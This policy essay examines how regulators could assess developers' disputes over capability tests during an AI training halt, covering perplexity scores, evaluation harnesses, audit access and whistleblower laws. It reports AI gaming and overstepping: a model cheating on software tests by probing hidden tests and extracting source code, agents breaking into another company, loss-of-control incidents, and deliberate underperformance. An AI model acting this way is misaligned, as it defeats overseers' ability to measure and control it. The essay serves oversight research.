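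Log-perplexity can mislead even as a measure of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model doesn't always get the better score, because the score also depends on confidence. Suppose a cautious model always gives the right token a probability of 60% and ranks it first. Its log-perplexity is 0.51. A more confident model gives the right token 95% on nine tokens out of ten, but only 30% on the tenth, where it ranks a wrong token first. Its log-perplexity is 0.17, which is lower and so much better, even though it gets one token in ten wrong and the cautious model gets them all right.

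A developer could exploit this by adding a step that flattens its model's probabilities, which would make the model look worse without changing its first choices. A regulator could undo this by rescaling each model's confidence to the level that gives it its best (lowest) score before comparing the models.

The last weakness Pachocki identifies is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model wouldn't reach 0. Suppose a developer lowers its model's score from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.60, the developer has eliminated 38% of the removable error. If the floor is 0.67, it has eliminated 67%. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A developer could then describe a big advance as a change of 0.01, and a regulator would find it hard to show that the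 advance was big.

### One model with two harnesses

Disputes of this kind have already happened over capability tests, though with no halt at stake. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model must figure out unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

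The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. In games that both setups solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the company said it was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved old problems in mathematics. OpenAI reran the test with its own harness, which retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

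The objection was self-serving, but Astra's results suggest that it was also right. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a danger test with a threshold of 80%, OpenAI would have had an interest in a lower score. It could have argued that Astra's true score was 62.7%, because only the Standard harness, which every developer's model can use, allows a fair comparison.

A common harness makes sense for ranking developers. But to decide whether a model is dangerous, the regulator needs the score from the best harness that an attacker or the developer could use, which for Astra is 99.9%. TNW found that many reports, including its own launch coverage, had compared scores from different harnesses by setting Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points instead of 92.

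### One model with three time horizons

Testers can also disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

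| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. Sol ranks below Mythos Preview or far above it, depending on the scoring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview had triggered a halt at 16 hours, Sol would have fallen below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under either alternative. Even under the standard rule, Sol's confidence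 interval extends well past 16 hours. The suite also has only five tasks, out of 228, designed to take 16 hours or more.

OpenAI could have made a reasonable case for 11.3 hours, since it comes from the evaluator's usual method and a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. For a cybersecurity threshold, finding a way into hidden source code may itself be the skill that worries the regulator. Counting cheating as failure also gives a developer that wants an exemption less reason to train its model not to cheat. Because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, a developer running its own test might be able to lower its model's score by changing a few sentences.

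METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend across models, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research. A regulator in the middle of a halt would probably also turn to the developer's own figures and to inference from other models, so a developer that made its model hard to measure would still be compared with its rivals.

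### What makes two models "similar"

Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme does not specify which of four possible criteria, such as architecture or compute, make two models similar. This favours a developer disputing the comparison, which needs only one criterion on which its model differs. If two frontier models have an independent 30% chance of differing materially on each criterion, they have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of differing on at least one.

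Log-perplexity would be a useful fifth criterion because it measures a result of training instead of an input. Two developers can use different architectures and still get the same score. But log-perplexity alone can't establish that two models are comparable, as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 show. MAI-2 Base and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol are similar by this measure, but the finished products could still differ greatly in capability if one company's later training is much better.

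A workable definition would depend on which capability had crossed the threshold. For a biological threshold, removing pathogen research from the training data matters, but a new architecture probably doesn't. For a threshold on AI research, later training in coding and reasoning matters more. The rule could presume that any model with an equal or lower score per byte than the model that crossed is similar, and let the developer rebut this by pointing to a difference that affects the relevant capability. It should not treat a model with a higher score as safe, because later training could close the gap.

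### Telling a fair objection from a convenient one

A regulator can often check whether a developer's objection is correct, even though it can't see the developer's motives. If B says that tokenizers explain why its model looks as strong as A's, converting to per-byte scores should remove the similarity. If B says that A succeeded only because of an unusual harness, a tester can give B's model an equivalent one. An objection that can't be tested in this way deserves less weight.

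Proving that the models aren't comparable shouldn't be enough for an exemption either. In the earlier example, if B proves that A's result has no bearing on its own model, the probability that B's model is above the threshold falls from 0.6 back to 0.2, which is still too high for an exemption. B would also need to pass a test of its own model, although the test would need a sensitivity of only 0.58 instead of 0.93. This requirement makes disputing comparability less attractive to a developer that expects to fail a decent test.

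Agreeing on the measure before any crossing would help, since developers would be less certain whom it would hurt. They could still make a guess, because OpenAI has published its scores and every other developer knows its own, so each can estimate whether a limit of 0.70 would stop it early or late. A company that is strongest at training after pretraining has reason to favour a limit on log-perplexity, while a company with strong base models has reason to oppose one. The regulator could ask every developer to file its objections to the measure in advance. It could then be more sceptical of an objection that a developer first raised after a rival's crossing, unless that developer had changed its methods since filing.

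An independent body could settle most arguments about test data by keeping a hidden test set of text from many fields, written after the models had finished training, and reporting scores per byte for each field. If B claims that its low log-perplexity only reflects familiarity with one kind of code, but its model also matches A's on law, chemistry and news, the claim is wrong. The testers would need the probabilities that the base model gives to each token, which is more than an ordinary customer sees. They would also have to replace the text regularly so that developers couldn't prepare for it.

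For capability tests, requiring a common harness would stop developers from choosing a weak one, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a common harness can badly underrate a model. It would be safer to run both the common harness and the best one available for each model, and to use the higher score when deciding on exemptions. For GPT-6 Astra, the two runs cost about $45,000 together. In the earlier payoff example, a month of training was worth $500 million to a close rival, so the expense is no reason to run only one.

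Finally, a regulator can hold developers to comparisons they made when a high score was good for business. OpenAI told customers in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", so it would struggle to argue that only the 62.7% counted. Microsoft would similarly struggle to deny that MAI-2 Base is comparable with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such statements shouldn't decide a case, because marketing comparisons can be wrong, but a regulator can reasonably require a developer to explain what has changed. Developers might respond by making vaguer claims, though these would be less persuasive to customers who want to know whose model is best.

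## Audit and access rights in laws, pledges and bills

Most of these checks need more access than a customer gets. A tester can't train a developer's model on correct examples, score its base model on a hidden text or read its test records unless the developer agrees or the law compels it. Five questions show how far a law or pledge would help a regulator that had to decide on exemptions from a scale-wide halt:

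1. Can outsiders test models that the developer hasn't released?
2. Who decides how much effort goes into elicitation?
3. Must the developer test at all?
4. What does a false or incomplete report cost?
5. Does one developer's crossing give anyone a right to test another developer's model?

| | Unreleased models | Elicitation effort | Duty to test | Cost of a false report | Right to test a rival after a crossing |
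|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Doubtful if the model is only for internal use | The Commission, in its own evaluations | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Not expressly |
| EU code of practice | Yes, before release, with exceptions | The developer, to a "state of the art" standard | Yes | No fine of its own | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | The developer | As its own framework provides | Up to $1m per violation | No |
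| New York's RAISE Act | No | The developer | As its own framework provides | Up to $1m, then $3m | No |
| White House accord | By agreement | Not fixed | Outside assessment of safety controls | None in law | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within an agreed scope | Evaluators, within that scope | No | Reputation | No |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes | Independent testers | Yes, plus a risk assessment before training | Ordinary liability remains | No |
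| Sanders and Casar's bill | Yes | A new federal department | Left to the department | Up to 20 years in prison for evading the ban | Not needed, since the department monitors every frontier system |

### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the powers it would need. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. This works much like an exemption from a scale-wide halt, with the burden of proof on the developer, but a successful argument only spares the developer some extra duties.

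Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and other information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents weren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an *API*, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code.

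Article 101 allows fines when a developer intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model. Including negligence eases a problem in the earlier deterrence calculation, where a regulator that couldn't prove what the developer knew might collect nothing. But a truthful report of a weak test isn't false, so to punish under-elicitation, the Commission would have to show that the test fell short of the state of the art. There is no agreement yet on how much testing that requires.

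The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. Such requests can obtain only existing results, so the Commission would need to run tests under Article 92 to catch under-elicitation.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore dispute the Commission's right to test models used only inside the company, which are the models a halt on training would most need to cover.

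A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, fills some of the gaps. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to minimise the risk of under-eliciting a model's capabilities, to match the effort a realistic attacker would make, and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. They also promise to bring in independent external evaluators unless they have searched and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment.

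To use the second exception, a developer must know enough about the other model to rule out relevant differences, and its own model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks. The exception lets a developer avoid outside testing by citing its model's similarity to a safe one, but similarity to a dangerous model does not create a duty to accept testing. A scale-wide halt would need such a duty at least as much as it would need the exception.

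The Act's scientific panel currently provides the nearest thing to a right to test a rival. The panel is a group of independent experts who can alert the Commission when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk, and an alert can start an Article 92 evaluation. If developer A's model crossed a threshold, the panel could cite that as part of its case for evaluating developer B's. But under the Act, A's crossing wouldn't be enough to justify an evaluation of B's model, and B could challenge the inference from A's model to its own before any test took place.

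### American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must follow the frameworks they publish and, when they release a model, publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. This duty covers unreleased models, but the state learns only what the developers tell it. Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they can comply by disclosing that they involved none.

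A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk carries a fine of up to $1 million. If continuing to train is worth $6 billion, as it was to the close rival in the earlier example, that fine deters a developer from lying only if the chance of detection is above 99.9%. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tested its model badly and sincerely believed the result might qualify, so the law does little to discourage developers from staying ignorant of their models' capabilities.

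New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows the same pattern, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which has developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei argues that such laws suited a time when the risks were still unclear, and that governments now need binding rules.

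Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would have helped a regulator track bad auditors, but would have created no new right to enter a developer's offices or test its models.

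General consumer law can also punish false statements. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Matching the $1.5 billion fine in the earlier example would take 600,000 violations at that rate, so the claim on profits matters far more. No court has ruled on the allegations.

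The case also shows that a developer's candour can be used against it. The complaint relies partly on what OpenAI itself told Bonta's office about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the company's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found. Other developers might respond by searching less for such incidents. Regulators could reduce this effect by promising lighter penalties for problems that developers find and report themselves.

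### The White House accord and testing by invitation

In the United States, outsiders usually test a frontier model at its developer's invitation. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits the companies to outside auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

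Testing by invitation has some value. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets outside teams apply their own methods. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said assessors of o3 received early versions as well as the candidates for launch. A tester who sees several versions can notice if the last one has become oddly weak.

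A developer that invites outside testers can also stop inviting them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers *may* engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the developer. During a halt, a developer would lose its exemption if an invited tester found a crossing, so developers would have reason to invite testers with less time, less skill or a narrower brief.

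### What a tester can learn from each kind of access

Casper and colleagues made the standard case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send the model queries and read its answers. *White-box* access adds the weights and internal activity, so the auditor can run stronger attacks on the model and train it further. Casper and colleagues also want *outside-the-box* access to the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. The table applies the idea to a developer that wants an exemption.

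| Access | What the tester can learn | What the developer can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The model's score with the tester's own harness and token budget | An ability that the model doesn't show when asked |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that appear after training on correct examples | Abilities for which nobody has a correct example |
| Weights | What happens inside the model, and whether two copies are the same model | The purpose of an odd training step |
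| Training logs and test records | Stronger earlier versions, discarded results and any training to fail | Tests that nobody ran |
| Staff interviews | Why a team stopped testing, and what it expected to find | Whatever staff fear to say |

The rows aren't strictly cumulative, since a developer can offer fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights. In the auditing game described earlier, testers who had the weights but couldn't train the models accused every harmless one, so a regulator that could secure only one of these kinds of access should probably choose fine-tuning.

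Records let an outsider judge the developer's effort without repeating every test. METR (2025) did this for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI had trained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what a malicious user might achieve. METR reviewed the method and recommended fine-tuning on biology material closer to the test, and OpenAI added a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. METR also recommended showing how scores on both the biological and cyber tests changed with more computing power, which OpenAI did for one test. Because METR was an invited reviewer, it could request the remaining results but could not require OpenAI to provide them.

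Testers need time as well as access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its staff first thought attackers couldn't use them. After more work, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents into an attack that succeeded about half the time. If the agreement had ended before they did that work, even an honest and skilled team might have reported that the product was safe.

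Deep access can also produce more evidence than people can read. After the Hugging Face incident, researchers from METR and another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer could therefore hand over all its material and still hide a result in it, at least from a small team.

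### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to overcome these limits by staying at the company. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. The Indian Express reports that at Anthropic the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

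Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and in October it gave employee-level access to a team of six from METR. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies. Several were positive, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects a group that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents.

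METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed nevertheless shows what deep access can add. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Public models alone could support the view that one model was a jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that view much harder to defend, a change that a regulator limited to released models would have missed.

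OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
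- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

All of this concerns how the models behave and whether OpenAI would catch them misbehaving. None of the four is responsible for determining whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold. Their reports could still expose a model that fails tests on purpose, but a regulator couldn't decide from them whether to grant an exemption. Mowshowitz adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal.

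Critics say the access also falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI picks the staff Apollo can approach. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

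OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes the company as saying that assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is more than most outside testers have had. Mowshowitz thinks the four firms are good choices and welcomes the pilots as a first step, but insists they don't meet Altman's promise.

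Both programmes depend on the company's consent, which is a weakness in a halt. The evaluators cannot stop a company from narrowing the scope or ending the arrangement when the stakes rise. A law could require a developer to keep its evaluators in place during a halt and to give them any record relevant to the capability in question.

### Trade secrets, security and auditors' ties

Developers limit access mainly because their training methods are valuable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI withhold material because of intellectual property, security risks or technical difficulty. OpenAI can also request redactions from the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

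Redacting a public report is very different from withholding evidence from the assessor. METR saw the evidence at Anthropic, but the company then redacted from the public report some of the findings that most informed METR's view of the risk, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public has to take those conclusions on trust, but a regulator wouldn't have to if it could read the full version under a duty of confidentiality like the Commission's under the AI Act. The public would then need only the verdict and an account of how hard the testers tried.

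Evidence that the assessor never sees is more troubling. In Dye's theory, silence is hard to interpret because others don't know whether the silent party has anything to report. Here, the assessor knows that the document exists and that the developer refused to produce it, so a regulator can reasonably assume, as Milgrom suggested, that it would have hurt the developer's case for an exemption.

Security is a stronger objection. Weights that leave a developer's premises are easier to steal, and a test of dangerous abilities can itself do harm. After incidents during outside cyber tests of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests to allow internet access or lower safeguards. Limiting internet access and keeping safeguards on are sensible precautions, but either can reduce a model's score, as under-elicitation does, even when the developer acts in good faith.

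Casper and colleagues reply that deep access doesn't require sending the weights anywhere. An auditor can work on the developer's premises, or use an API that permits fine-tuning and exposes the model's internal activity. For the most dangerous tests, the developer could lower the safeguards inside an isolated copy of the environment. If the auditor must test with restrictions, it should say so in its report, and the regulator should assume the tests were less sensitive.

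The auditor's independence is a separate problem. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though he notes that Goodfire turned the offer down. He also compares Goodfire's assessment to contract work.

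Auditors in the Gujarat trial reported far more violations once the plants stopped choosing and paying them. The evidence doesn't show that either firm will bias its findings, but nothing about AI suggests that its auditors would be immune to the same pressure. Anthropic says that the standards for funding and access are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. Nonprofit funding works for a few evaluators, but for a whole industry under a halt, a levy on developers and a regulator that assigns the auditors would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

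### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold. It would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's deployment, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. His essay of 30 November went further. Common Dreams summarises its five principles for legislation:

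1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Models must meet safety thresholds before their developer can advance further.

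The first principle would narrow the largest gap in existing laws. Amodei wants independent audits of the risk assessments, which Mowshowitz strongly supports, so a developer could no longer avoid outside scrutiny by keeping its best model in-house. The waiting period would also give auditors two or three months to test a model before it contributed to the next one. A developer would then gain less from a false report, because it would last only until the auditors finished.

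The proposal would still act on one developer at a time. If developer A's model failed its tests, the government could block it, but developer B would keep training until its own model failed. Lawmakers could add a sixth principle that lets testers examine every other model at the same scale once they confirm that one model has crossed a threshold. They would test for the same capability, using the harness that revealed it. Developers should find this easier to accept than an automatic halt, because those with harmless models would lose a few weeks to testing instead of a year of training.

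Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the legislation, and Mowshowitz agrees. But the earlier argument that liability encourages firms to learn about their risks applied to firms that must pay for harm however careful they were. Under a standard of reasonable care, a developer could defend itself by showing that it tested as much as everyone else. If small token budgets are common practice, that defence might succeed.

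Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that case-by-case testing can work. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any exemption, but it has less force against using tests to stop a model, because a test result that shows danger is much easier to trust than one that shows none. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and suggests embedded evaluators as a partial answer.

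### The capability that Sanders and Casar would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains a permanent ban as well as the temporary pause described earlier. Unlike the pause, which depends on compute, the ban depends on capability, so it gives developers a reason to understate what their models can do.

The sponsors have described the banned capability in two slightly different ways. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition from the launch on 23 September, which covers AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that performs at or above the human level "across a broad range of domains or tasks", AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI that could plan and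 carry out humanity's disempowerment.

The summary's version is wider, because it would cover a model that equals people without surpassing them, and "a broad range" could be much less than "most". The phrase about easy modification matters most for testing. It covers abilities that a better harness or a little fine-tuning would bring out, so a developer couldn't escape the definition by showing only that the model failed in its current form. Of the texts in the table, this one comes closest to making elicitation part of the definition of the offence. Neither version includes a test or a score, and developers could argue for years about what counts as "easily" or "broad".

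People who evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty. If that penalty cost a company $500 billion, a detection rate of only about 1% would be enough to deter a false report, by the earlier calculation. But a regulator might hesitate to impose it over an ambiguous test result, and developers would count on that. The bill is also unlikely to pass Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of leading developers endorsed it anyway, including one from OpenAI's safety staff.

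### Whistleblowers

Staff like these may be the only people who know that a test stopped too soon. An auditor can read every record and still not learn that a manager told an engineer not to try the better harness she had suggested.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer can't punish them for telling the authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting these concerns. An engineer who runs capability tests would probably qualify, but an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed the same danger or violation might not. An embedded evaluator probably wouldn't qualify, because they work for someone else.

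Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected contractors as well as employees who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in 2025, proposed similar protection for contractors.

Under-elicitation is hard to fit into any of these laws. "We could have tested harder" describes neither a specific danger nor, in most places, a breach of the law. That would change if developers had to log each test's token budget, the methods they tried, the suggestions they rejected and their reason for stopping. A manager who wanted a weak test would then have to write down either an honest reason, which an auditor could read, or a false one, which an employee could report as a violation.

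Employees must also believe the protection is real. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He takes no position on whether the company was justified, but expects the dismissals to discourage others. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

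Under Apollo's terms, an employee with a concern can't rely on the embedded team to hear it in confidence unless OpenAI has approved the contact. The team also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently, although the team can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. These rules protect the company from rumours, but they also make the team a poor recipient for a whistleblower's report. A regulator would therefore need its own channel, open to anyone who works on the model.
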